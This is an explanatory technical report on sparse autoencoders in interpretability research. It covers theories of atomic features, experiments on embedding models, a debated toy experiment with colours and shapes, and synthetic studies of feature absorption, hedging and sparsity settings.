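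For K = 2, the proof works roughly as follows. Inputs with red and triangle fill a region of a plane, and a dictionary that reconstructs them well must have two latents that span nearly the same plane. The difficult step, which uses the isometry condition, is to show that the dictionary can't cover the plane piecemeal with many different pairs of latents. Inputs with red and circle lie in another plane, which meets the first only along the "red" direction. The latent that the two pairs share must therefore be close to "red". A "red triangle" latent lies in only one of the planes, so it can't be the shared latent.

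The guarantee is numerically weak. If atom frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of the SAE's width, so quadrupling the width only doubles the number. For K = 32, the proof's formula for the constant C gives a value above 10³⁰⁰⁰, even with every other quantity at its most favourable value. The condition then holds for no atom unless the dictionary has room for practically all of them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and SAEs recovered far more atoms in their simulations. These used 4,096 atoms with eight active per input, and at one typical setting about 94–96% of latents in smaller SAEs had a latent with a similar firing pattern in every larger one. The widest SAE had exactly as many latents as there were atoms, so the simulations don't test what happens when an SAE has more latents than atoms.

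Training may also fail to find the kind of dictionary the theorem describes. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data with 256 known features. Their reconstruction error was close to the lowest possible, but none recovered all the features, and overall they matched only 0.42% of them. None merged a pair of features into one latent either. They used about ten times as many active latents as the data required, so the theorem does not apply to them despite their low error. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, 2025) finds that the main training objectives have spurious optima, where training can settle on the wrong features.

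### Parents and children

Theorem 2 does not cover hierarchies such as "starts with S" and "short", because the child never occurs without the parent. Theorem 3 covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has a latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child, but it doesn't guarantee their directions. For a parent with strength z_p and a child with strength z_c, the following holds for any number λ:

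z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

Both sides use two latents, so neither is sparser. If λ = −1, the child's direction becomes the composite a_c + a_p, and the parent's strength becomes z_p − z_c. When the two strengths are always equal, the parent latent is then silent wherever the child fires, which is feature absorption. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the strengths vary freely. The child is then sometimes stronger than the parent, so a negative λ would give the parent latent a negative activation, which is not allowed. The theorem doesn't establish whether "short" is ever stronger than "starts with S" in a real language model, which is an empirical question.

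Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a different conclusion for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. The paper derives conditions that every local optimum of the L1 objective must satisfy, without assuming that the data come from sparse features. For a pair of latents, the condition concerns the inputs on which latent 1 is off. On each of these inputs, latent 2's score is its activation minus its average activation, divided by that average, so the score is −1 when latent 2 is off. The negative of the cosine between the two latents' directions must lie between the lowest and highest scores. If latent 2 is a child that fires only when its parent, latent 1, does, every score is −1, so the cosine must be 1 and the two latents must point in the same direction. A parent and child therefore can't coexist as separate latents, and Dorrell concludes that dictionary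 learning of this kind inevitably splits hierarchies.

Separate latents for independent features pass this test, but so does a combined code with the latents "red only", "triangle only" and "red triangle". These latents never fire together, and Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive latents pass whatever their directions, if each is off at least half the time. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, so this doesn't show that the combined code is optimal.

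Dorrell also proves the limit described in the previous section, where a very wide dictionary under an L1 penalty does best with one latent for every distinct direction in the data. Peng and colleagues instead expect a wider dictionary to recover more atoms. The results are compatible because they concern different objectives. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents at the true K and require the isometry condition, while Dorrell penalises total activation and requires neither. Dorrell's proof needs about N²/2 latents for N data points, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for the 90 million texts that Peng and colleagues used, so it indicates which solutions the penalty favours, not what any trained SAE will look like.

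### Which latents persist across widths

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines and similar systems compare with the vectors of other texts. They trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072, increasing k from 32 to 128 as width grew.

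If wider SAEs recover the same atoms and add rarer ones, many latents of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. A latent counted as persistent if each larger SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, with each latent used in at most one match.

| Width | k | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Gemini latents matched in a repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
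| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The repeat run used the same width and k but a different random seed. At width 32,768, almost half of the latents had no match even in the repeat run, so the data and the objective don't determine them. The persistent latents tended to fire often, as the theory predicts. At width 4,096, comparing firing patterns instead of directions gave similar figures, 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

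Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never have a cosine above 0.1, so these matches are not due to chance. But the cosine between "red" and an equal mixture of "red" and "triangle" is 0.707, just above the threshold, so a latent for "red" alone in one SAE can match a composite in another. The researchers repeated the count with a threshold of 0.8, which excludes equal mixtures but still allows a mixture of four parts red to three parts triangle.

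Even an exact match across widths would not show that a latent is atomic, because if two features nearly always occur together, SAEs of every width may learn the same composite for them. Losing latents as width grows would still count against the theory. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that the new latents in a wider SAE may improve the training objective without recovering more features.

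In a second test, Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of width 16,384 trained on five mixtures of texts, including one built from Wikipedia-based collections and one without them. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across mixtures. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually almost none did. The overlap between SAEs is thus more than a by-product of similar data. However, PCA is a weak baseline because it has no sparsity constraint and its directions depend heavily on which topics dominate the data. A composite that is common in both mixtures would also count as shared. A more informative test would compare data in which two features usually occur together with data in which they usually don't.

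### Parent features that disappear and return

For the hierarchy test, the researchers used labeled categories based on the first one or two letters of a word, the country and continent of a city, and the taxonomic groups of a species. For each category, they picked the single latent that best detected it and scored that latent on held-out examples. Average scores were highest at width 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies, so parent and child categories could both have good latents in the same large SAE. No SAE could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers embedded questions like "what continent is Paris in" instead.

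Some parents were recovered less well at intermediate dictionary widths than at smaller or larger ones. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". At width 2,048, the best latent fired on only 24% and 34%, and narrower latents for "ab" and "ap" fired instead. At width 131,072, the figures were 95% and 93%. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale splitting, and it also occurred for other letters.

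The larger SAEs were also allowed more active latents. When the researchers trained the smaller SAEs with k = 128, the same as the largest, the dip disappeared. They infer that splitting may result mainly from setting k too low. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that an SAE mixes features when its L0 is too small. Because k varied along with width, the return of the "a" latent is not good evidence for an effect of width alone.

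However, the same control reduced persistence. With k = 128, the share of persistent latents at width 4,096 fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. A small SAE thus seems to need a smaller k than a large one for its latents to persist, but a larger k to keep parent features whole. Peng and colleagues read the lower persistence as support for the common practice of raising k with width.

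### Molecules

Peng and colleagues explain these changes with a model in which small SAEs learn "molecules", their name for latents with composite directions. Suppose that "pet" is always active when "cat" or "dog" is, that all strengths are 1, and that cats and dogs are equally common. The directions the SAE learns then depend on how many latents are available for these three features.

| Latents for the family | Their directions, before normalising | Active on a cat | Squared error on a cat |
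|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 |

With two latents, no latent fires on all pets, which corresponds to the missing "a" latent at width 2,048. With three, the SAE can represent the atoms, but in this example doing so doesn't reduce the error and takes an extra active latent. An SAE that is short of active latents would therefore keep the two composites however wide it was. The third latent reduces the error only if k is large enough and the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately, because a fixed "pet + cat" latent then leaves an error. In this model, composites form when an SAE is too narrow or too sparse, and they should split into atoms when both limits are relaxed.

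To look for molecules in real SAEs, the researchers treated the latents of the 131,072-wide Gemini SAE as stand-ins for atoms and wrote the latent directions of smaller SAEs as sums of them. One latent in the SAE of width 4,096 fires on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on questions about the Transformers franchise. The largest terms in its sum were latents for the word "transform" (0.68), the franchise (0.20), the idea of change (0.17), electrical transformers (0.16) and combined geometric transformations (0.06). The full sum has 17 terms and a cosine of 0.975 with the latent, so it accounts for about 95% of the latent's squared length. Choosing 17 terms in the same way from 131,072 random directions would account for only about 10% of the squared length of a random target.

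This latent has a composite direction, but it fires on any one of several loosely related topics rather than only when they occur together, so it is polysemantic. Its direction is also a poor guide to when it fires. "Change" is one of the larger components of the "transform" latent, yet many texts that activate the "change" latent in the wide SAE don't activate the "transform" latent at all.

In the molecular model, as in Till's explanation, similar latents cluster because they share a component. In an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found latents for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues suggest that these latents share a "San Francisco" atom, which the SAE was too sparse to represent separately. They tested the idea on the Gemini latents for prefixes starting with "a". The median cosine between these latents was 0.144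 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at width 131,072. Here too, k rose with width, from 64 to 128, so either change could have caused the drop.

These results depend on how well the proxies stand in for atoms, and Peng and colleagues don't claim that the proxies are certified atoms. At width 131,072, the prefix latents in the analysis are themselves the proxies, so each one decomposes into itself by construction. Some latents at that width also look like combinations. One, labeled "fast-food calorie questions", fires on questions such as how many calories are in a Burger King vanilla cone. It may have a direction of its own, or it may be "fast food" plus "calories", and the experiments don't distinguish the two. There is also no larger SAE in which to check whether the latents at this width persist. Leask and colleagues do the reverse, breaking latents of a wide SAE into more general parts. Finding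 that one dictionary's directions are sums of another's does not by itself show which dictionary has the atoms.

Testing on embedding models also limits the results. An embedding is a model's final output, so no later layers could use "red triangle" as a unit, and Peng and colleagues did not test how changing a latent affects a model's behaviour. The experiments therefore concern which atoms describe the vectors, not which units a model computes with. The embeddings also represent whole texts, while most of the disputed composites, such as "the" in mathematical prose, come from activations on single tokens.

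*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, also predicts that SAEs for different embedding models share features. In the later paper, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (about 8%) in the widest Gemini SAE had a counterpart in the Nemotron SAE with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, the share rises to about 21%. No other group appears to have published a replication or a rebuttal. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next place to test their predictions.

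## The colour-and-shape toy experiment and the dispute over its result

Nobody has a list of the features in a real embedding model, so Peng and colleagues had to use the latents of a large SAE as stand-ins for atoms. In a toy model, researchers choose the features themselves and can compare them with what the SAE finds. Evan Anders, Clement Neo, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and Jessica Howard did this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a LessWrong post that tested Till's argument about the L1 penalty. Their SAEs learned combinations of the built-in features instead of the individual features. Some readers replied that the SAEs had worked correctly, and Anders later partly agreed.

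### Two colours and two shapes

The data are a smaller version of Olah's coloured shapes, with two colours and two shapes. The post gives these features abstract labels, but this report calls them red, blue, triangle and circle. Every input has exactly one colour and one shape, and the four combinations are equally common. The strength of each feature present is a random number between 0 and 1. The colour and shape in an input always have the same strength in one data set and independent strengths in the other.

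The network is the ReLU output model that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. It compresses the four strengths x into a vector h of two numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature's column in W is its direction in the two-dimensional hidden space. To compute the output for "red", the network takes the dot product of h with the "red" direction, adds an offset, and replaces a negative result with zero.

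Anders and colleagues found that the trained network stored red and blue in opposite directions along one line, and triangle and circle in opposite directions along a perpendicular line, an arrangement called antipodal storage. With suitable axes, red is (1, 0), blue is (−1, 0), triangle is (0, 1) and circle is (0, −1). A red triangle with strengths 0.8 and 0.5 becomes h = (0.8, 0.5). Its dot products with the four directions are 0.8 for red, −0.8 for blue, 0.5 for triangle and −0.5 for circle. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only red and triangle at the right strengths.

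The researchers were surprised that the network used superposition, because each feature occurs in half of the inputs, and networks with one set of uncorrelated features use superposition only when the features are rare. But superposition causes no interference here, since two features that share a line never occur together.

### What the SAEs learned

The researchers then trained SAEs on the vectors h, giving each SAE four latents, enough for one per feature. The loss was the fraction of each input's squared length that the SAE failed to reconstruct, plus λ times the L1. They fixed the decoder directions at length one and tried five learning rates (from 0.00003 to 0.003) and five values of λ (from 0.01 to 1), with five training runs at each setting.

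When colour and shape had equal strengths, the SAEs tended strongly to learn directions between the axes, such as one between blue and triangle. At the setting the post shows in detail, all five SAEs learned pairs, and only one had any latent for a separate feature. Changing the learning rate or λ did not seem to fix this.

The researchers expected independent strengths to make combinations less prominent, but the SAEs learned the combinations more cleanly, with latents almost exactly on the diagonals at nearly every setting. A few runs with high learning rates and small λ did learn the separate features, but other runs at the same settings learned combinations and reached a lower loss.

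Pairs are arguably the natural units of data in which a colour always comes with a shape, so the researchers also trained SAEs on data where 75% of inputs contained only one feature. The rest contained a pair whose two features had independent strengths. Each feature appeared alone in 18.75% of inputs, and each pair in 6.25%. At some settings, the best of the five SAEs learned the separate features, which had never happened when every input was a pair. At other settings, it still learned combinations, and neither the learning rate nor λ predicted which would happen.

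### The failed cosine penalty

Anders and colleagues also tested Till's proposal to penalise decoder directions that are not at right angles to each other. They added the average cosine similarity between pairs of latents to the loss in one version and the average absolute cosine similarity in another. Neither version helped the SAEs find the separate features.

The plain average gives both solutions the same penalty. Four latents along the axes form a cross, and four along the diagonals form the same cross rotated by 45 degrees. Each cross has four pairs of latents at right angles and two pairs pointing in opposite directions.

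The absolute version has another problem: it penalises opposite directions as much as identical ones. In some runs, two latents collapsed onto the same direction and stayed there. Suppose two latents both point along (1, 0) and the others point along (0, 1) and (0, −1). No latent covers (−1, 0), so one of the duplicates should rotate to point that way. Its absolute cosines with the other three latents add up to 1 both before and after the rotation, but at 45 degrees each is 0.71, for a total of 2.12. Gradual training would have to raise the penalty along the way without lowering it in the end, so the latents stay together.

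These failures depend on the model having only two dimensions for four latents, since four directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular. With more dimensions, "red" and "triangle" can be perpendicular, and a "red triangle" latent would overlap with both, so the penalty would act on that overlap. The researchers cautioned that the penalty might still help in other models.

### Does the data contain the original features?

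Ali Shehper, one of the commenters, argued that the SAEs had succeeded. The plane that contains blue and triangle has infinitely many perpendicular pairs of axes, and the researchers had arbitrarily picked one. The SAE is trained only on the vectors h, and nothing in them favours the original axes over any others. He thought adding terms to the loss would not help, because the same data could have come from a different set of features. He noted that he had neither formalised nor tested this argument.

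The critique *Methodological disaster zone* similarly argues that real data is unlikely to meet the conditions for a unique sparse code.

Shehper's conclusion is right for the data with equal strengths, although the data favour particular axes. Every input has the form (±a, ±a), so all inputs lie on the two diagonals. Four features that point along the diagonals and occur one at a time could produce exactly the same data, and this would be the simpler description.

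The objection is too strong when the strengths are independent. The inputs then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes. Coordinates along those axes are independent, so knowing how red an input is doesn't help predict its shape. Coordinates along the diagonals are not independent, because an input in the far corner of the square has the largest possible value on one diagonal, 1.41, and must have 0 on the other. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates, could therefore recover the original axes, but the L1 objective doesn't use this information.

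The network's weights also give a reason to prefer the original axes. The network computes its output for "red" as a dot product with the "red" direction. If someone rotated h by 45 degrees before the output layer, a red triangle with both strengths at 0.5 would move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.71), and the network would output a triangle with no colour. An SAE trained only on h gets no information about how the network uses it. The researchers knew the right answer because they had decided what the network should output. For a language model, they would have to find out which directions the later layers use.

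Anders replied that he counted the result as a failure because researchers use SAEs to find the underlying features, and an SAE that can't recover known features casts doubt on that use. Shehper suggested that this might not be so bad, because the SAE still represented all four directions. In Till's examples, by contrast, some features were missing. Anders agreed that this was promising. The original features are easy to recover in the toy model. Adding half of "red triangle" to half of "red circle" gives "red", because triangle and circle point in opposite directions and cancel.

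Anders did not expect this to work in language models. An SAE there might have latents for "the" in context A, "the" in context B and "the" in context C, and he did not know how to recover a plain "the" feature from them, if one exists. The contexts would not cancel the way triangle and circle do. If "the" and the three contexts are equally strong and at right angles to one another, the average of the three latents has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with "the". Averaging over more contexts would bring it closer to 1, but this requires knowing which latents to average.

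### Why L1 prefers the diagonals

A commenter named Lawrence gave a more specific explanation, based on the L1 penalty. For a red triangle with strength A in both features, one diagonal latent has an L1 norm of 1.41A, while two latents along the axes have a total of 2A. He added that the principal components of both data sets lie on the diagonals, and that the SAE was capturing these.

The comparison of activations is correct, but the claim about principal components is not. In both data sets, the variance is 1/3 in every direction, so principal component analysis does not favour the diagonals over the axes. The L1 penalty gives the diagonals their advantage, which can be calculated for each data set.

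Suppose an input has a colour with strength a and a shape with strength b. Latents along the axes reconstruct it exactly with an L1 of a + b. Latents along the diagonals also reconstruct it exactly, using activations of (a + b)/1.41 and |a − b|/1.41. These add up to 1.41 times the larger of a and b. For strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, the L1 is 1.3 for the axes and 1.13 for the diagonals. Averaging over all inputs gives the following:

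| Data | Average L1, latents on the axes | Average L1, latents on the diagonals | What the SAEs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a pair, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 | Mostly combinations, often not exactly on the diagonals |
| Always a pair, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 | Diagonals at almost every setting |
| 75% single features | 0.63 | 0.77 | Separate features at some settings, combinations at others |

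For pairs with independent strengths, the diagonals lower the L1 by only about 6%. This agrees with the researchers' observation that runs with combinations reached a lower loss than runs with separate features. The small size of the reduction may also explain why the exceptions occurred at small λ. At λ = 0.01, the difference in the loss is only about 0.0006 per input, while failing to reconstruct an input at all would add 1, so little pushes an SAE off the axes if it starts near them.

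The size of the saving doesn't explain why SAEs learned combinations more cleanly with independent strengths than with equal ones, since the saving is five times as large with equal strengths. It also doesn't explain why they learned combinations when 75% of inputs contained a single feature. A feature on its own needs one latent on the axes but two on the diagonals, so the penalty is lower on the axes once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. At 75%, an SAE that learned the diagonals did so despite the penalty. Anders and colleagues listed this case as evidence that the L1 penalty causes SAEs to find combinations, but these numbers count against that reading.

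### Composite directions without conjunctive firing

The diagonal latents match the combined code only when colour and shape have equal strengths. In that case, the "red triangle" latent fires only on red triangles. Its activation is zero on red circles and blue triangles because their vectors are at right angles to it.

When the two features vary independently in strength, a red circle can have strengths 0.8 and 0.5, which gives the vector (0.8, −0.5). Its dot product with the "red triangle" direction is (0.8 − 0.5)/1.41 = 0.21, so the latent fires on an input that contains no triangle. The latent must fire here to correct for the difference between the two strengths. In an exact reconstruction, the "red triangle" latent fires on every red triangle, on red circles where red is the stronger feature, and on blue triangles where triangle is the stronger feature. That is half of all inputs,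 the same share as for a plain "red" latent. The composed features in this data set therefore combine colour and shape only in their directions, not in when they fire.

The diagonals don't reduce L0 either. With independent strengths, both dictionaries use two latents on a typical input, so training a TopK SAE with k = 2 wouldn't favour one over the other. The result is specific to the L1 penalty, and even an SAE that strongly favours diagonal directions doesn't necessarily have a detector for each combination.

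### SAEs that missed their own optimum

Till commented that many of the SAEs had not found the best solution for their own training objective. With equal strengths, the best solution for any value of λ is to point the four latents exactly along the diagonals, because every input then needs only one latent and has the lowest possible L1. Very few settings came close to it. This problem added to his earlier concern that the objective was misaligned with what researchers want. He suspected that the cause was the model's tiny size, because an SAE with so few parameters can easily get stuck in a local minimum.

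Anders agreed that the solutions seemed optimal for neither L1 nor reconstruction, and said he did not really understand why. He called the setup extremely pathological and mentioned preliminary results in which larger dictionaries were less likely to get stuck.

This matters most for the data with 75% single features. If the SAE with the lowest loss of the five runs learned combinations even though separate features would have had a lower loss, then the combinations came from the training process rather than the objective. The composite direction looks the same in a finished SAE in both cases, but the remedies differ. Changing the penalty addresses a bad objective, whereas extra latents or more restarts might help an SAE that got stuck during training.

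### What survives

Anders conceded to Lawrence that when the features had equal strengths, the data's true features were not the ones he had claimed, so the SAE wasn't really learning composed features there. He wished he had started with independent strengths. He was right about the data, but the network still computed a separate output for each of the four features, so the SAE's directions were not the ones the network used. After a month of further attempts, he also doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

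The result holds for pairs with independent strengths. The colour and the shape varied independently, the network read them along separate directions, and the SAE had enough latents to represent each one. The L1 penalty still favoured mixed directions, and training usually found them. So a dictionary can produce composite directions that don't correspond to the units the network uses. But the mixed directions had only a small advantage, which disappears if even a quarter of the inputs contain only one of the two features. In ordinary text, most features presumably occur without any particular partner.

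Till expected common combinations to displace rare features when a dictionary is too narrow. This experiment did not test that prediction, because it had enough latents and no rare features. Till pointed out in the comments that a test would require features with different frequencies.

Using two colours and two shapes is also unusually favourable to combinations, because there are as many pairs as separate features, four of each. Because of antipodal storage, an SAE only has to rotate its four directions by 45 degrees to switch between encoding the features and encoding the pairs. With more colours and shapes, the pairs would outnumber the features, and each pair would be rarer relative to its parts.

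Logan Riggs, another commenter, mentioned an earlier experiment by Lee Sharkey and colleagues with many more features and dimensions, in which some training settings recovered the synthetic data perfectly. Anders was glad to hear it but wondered whether the problem might return, even in a large model, for a few features that nearly always occur together and almost never with anything else. Most of the experiment's measures were averages over all features, which could hide such a failure. Riggs agreed that someone would have to build those correlations into the data and look at the affected features directly.

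## Toy experiments that vary correlation, frequency and dictionary width

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published the experiment that Riggs mentioned. They wanted to know whether an SAE could recover known features at all, and were slightly surprised that it could. Their 512 features were random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and each input was the sum of about five of them, with random strengths between 0 and 1. To imitate real activations, they made some features much rarer than others and used a random covariance matrix so that some tended to occur together.

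SAEs with as many latents as features recovered the feature directions almost perfectly at L1 weights from about 0.03 to 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times wider did nearly as well. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduces the result and provides the code.

This result is measured by mean max cosine similarity, which takes the cosine between each true feature and its closest latent and averages over all the features. If five pairs of features had merged into five latents, each of those ten features would have a cosine of 0.71 with its closest latent, but the average over 512 features would still be 0.994. The score is also unaffected by latents that aren't the closest match to any feature, so a dictionary eight times too wide could contain all 512 features and 3,584 composites and still score 1. The Conjecture team found latents that never fired in their larger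 dictionaries, which can't be composites, but did not report what the other spare latents represented.

One of the researchers later regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents. At the same nominal weight, a dictionary eight times wider had an eighth of the penalty, and a weaker penalty reduces the pressure on an SAE to combine features. The team also never varied the strength of the correlations, and listed this as one possible reason their results on a language model looked different.

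### More latents than features

*Broken Latents*, a December 2024 post from the group that first described feature absorption, compares each latent with every true feature, which makes composites easy to see. Its simplest data set has four orthogonal features, each present on 20% of inputs, independently of the others, and always with strength 1.

An SAE with eight latents learned a separate latent for each of these four features. Of the four spare latents, two never fired, one duplicated another latent, and one combined two of the features. When both of those features were present, only the combined latent fired, so it was composite in both direction and firing. The two features occurred together on 4% of inputs, the rate expected by chance, so composites don't require correlated features if the dictionary has spare latents. Spare latents don't always become composites, since all six pairs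 of features were equally common and only one pair got a latent.

A tied SAE, in which each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, learned the four features and left the other four latents unused. Tied SAEs can't use the combined code well, because the negative encoder weights that keep the plain latents off would also appear in their decoder directions and spoil the reconstruction of single features. The tied SAE with spare latents also recovered a parent feature and two children that never occurred without it. The researchers did not run that test with an ordinary SAE.

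### One feature that never occurs without another

*Broken Latents* summarises an earlier experiment in which an ordinary SAE had four latents for four features, and one feature (the child) occurred only when another (the parent) did. The SAE learned the two unrelated features correctly and showed full absorption for the parent and child. The child's latent therefore has a composite direction, but its firing doesn't show whether it detects the child or the pair, because the child never occurs without the parent.

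*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that when the strengths of parent and child vary relative to each other, the parent latent sometimes fires weakly on inputs with the child and sometimes not at all. A combined direction would produce this pattern, because the parent latent only has to supply whatever strength the parent has beyond the child's. Absorption can also happen when the features don't always occur together, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

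Tying the encoder to the decoder fixed the problem in this toy model too. But tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still had something that looked like absorption. The researchers wondered whether width explained the difference, since a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

### Fewer latents than features

One toy experiment used a data set with 20 features in 50 dimensions and trained SAEs with only five latents. The features ranged from rare and strong (strength 20) to common and weak (strength 1). Leaving out a feature adds its squared strength to the reconstruction error each time it occurs, so the SAE should learn the five features with the largest frequency times squared strength. These were features 4 to 8, counting from 0, with strengths from 16 down to 12. When all the features were independent, both tied and ordinary SAEs learned exactly these five, without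 mixing in any others.

Till predicted that common combinations would displace rare features in a narrow dictionary. None did here, but these settings made displacement practically impossible. At an L1 weight of 0.01, the largest that the post mentions, a combined latent for two features of strength 12 lowers the loss by about 0.07 each time they occur together. Leaving out a feature of strength 12 raises the loss by about 144 each time it occurs. The pair would therefore have to occur about 2,000 times as often as the missing feature for displacement to lower the total loss. A fair test would need weaker features or a much stronger penalty.

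The researchers then made feature 12 occur whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. Feature 12 is too weak to get its own latent. In the tied SAE, the latents for features 5 and 7 each included some of feature 12 and a negative amount of the other's main feature, which kept the two latents perpendicular. If each latent has a weight of 1 on its main feature and 0.5 on feature 12, its weight on the other's main feature must be −0.125. Because all five latents were already perpendicular, Till's proposed penalty on overlapping decoder directions would not have helped.

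These latents have composite directions, but they do not fire only when the features occur together. The latent for feature 7 fires strongly when feature 7 is present and weakly when feature 12 occurs alone, so a histogram of its activations has several separate peaks. The researchers used this separation to repair the SAE. They added a loss term that penalises a latent's overlap with any input on which it fires at less than 70% of its maximum, and the tied SAE then learned the five features cleanly. The researchers struggled to make this work on language models, where they suspect the peaks overlap.

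When feature 6 was the parent of features 5 and 7 instead, the SAE represented all three with only two latents. It used the free latent for feature 3, which it had previously left out, so mixing features made room for another feature instead of displacing it. The repair gave features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 clean latents but lost feature 6, the most important one, entirely. Putting the 20 features in 19 dimensions, so that they overlapped slightly, gave noisier versions of the same results.

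### How much of the child gets mixed in

In *Broken Latents*, an SAE with a single latent learned a combination of a parent feature and its two children, rather than the parent alone as might be expected. The parent occurred on 30% of inputs, and each child on 40% of those. The latent left out a fourth feature that was independent of the other three. Tied and ordinary SAEs gave nearly the same result.

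For one parent and one child, both with strength 1, the best direction can be calculated. Take a tied latent with no threshold and no L1 penalty. If the child is present on a fraction q of the inputs that contain the parent, the reconstruction error is lowest when the child's weight in the latent, relative to the parent's, is

r = tan(½ · arctan(2q / (1 − q)))

| Parent inputs that also contain the child | Child's weight relative to the parent's |
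|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.62 |
| 75% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The latent includes some of the child feature at any nonzero co-occurrence rate. The formula matches a trained SAE in *Feature Hedging*, where the child was present on 20% of the parent's inputs and had about a quarter of the parent's weight in the latent. A larger L1 penalty didn't help, because the child never occurs alone, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often.

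*Feature Hedging* also covers negatively correlated features. When the second feature was present on 10% of inputs with the first and 20% of inputs without it, the latent took on a negative amount of the second feature, and a larger penalty again made no difference. When the two features were independent, the latent was clean, but the SAE's constant offset absorbed some of the second feature. With one latent per feature, the SAE learned both features correctly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated.

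The same paper tests whether width has this effect in a language model. If a narrow SAE has mixed a missing feature into its existing latents, adding latents and continuing to train should pull that feature back out. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the shift was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, a single new latent fired on CSS scripts in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of that direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such scripts.

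### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if it can't use enough of them at once. The smallest test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. One feature is positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all the features. They then started an SAE from the correct solution but allowed it an L0 of only 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the correlated feature, but no component of each other. When they made the correlation negative, the component was negative too. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of "Harry Potter" just because the two rarely occur together.

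An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but less of it. In their data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents, while at an L0 of 5 mixing affected every latent. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much of the variance as a dictionary of the true features with the same L0, even though their latents barely resembled the features. Researchers who choose between SAEs by comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. The right L0 was easier to reach with JumpReLU SAEs, since a wide range of penalty weights led to an L0 close to the true one.

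In these tests, the latents' directions mix features. The combined latents from the eight-latent SAE, which fire only when both features are present, are a separate effect with a different cause.

### Larger synthetic data sets

Apart from Conjecture's, the experiments so far have at most 50 features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard synthetic data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, such as animal, dog and golden retriever, in which a child never occurs without its parent and siblings never occur together. Random correlations also link the features. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

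Each latent was scored as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction, using F1, which combines how often the latent is right when it fires with how many of the feature's occurrences it catches. No SAE scored above about 0.88. Linear probes, which learn from labelled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features. The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the input by themselves.

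The benchmark doesn't count composite latents. Its average score falls both when a latent mixes two features equally and when a latent misses half of a single feature's occurrences. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, reconstruction improved for most SAEs while F1 fell slightly, as they would expect if SAEs were mixing correlated features. They suspect that hierarchy and overlap between directions have a much larger effect than correlation in this data set. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check whether common scores for language-model SAEs track how well an SAE recovers the true features.

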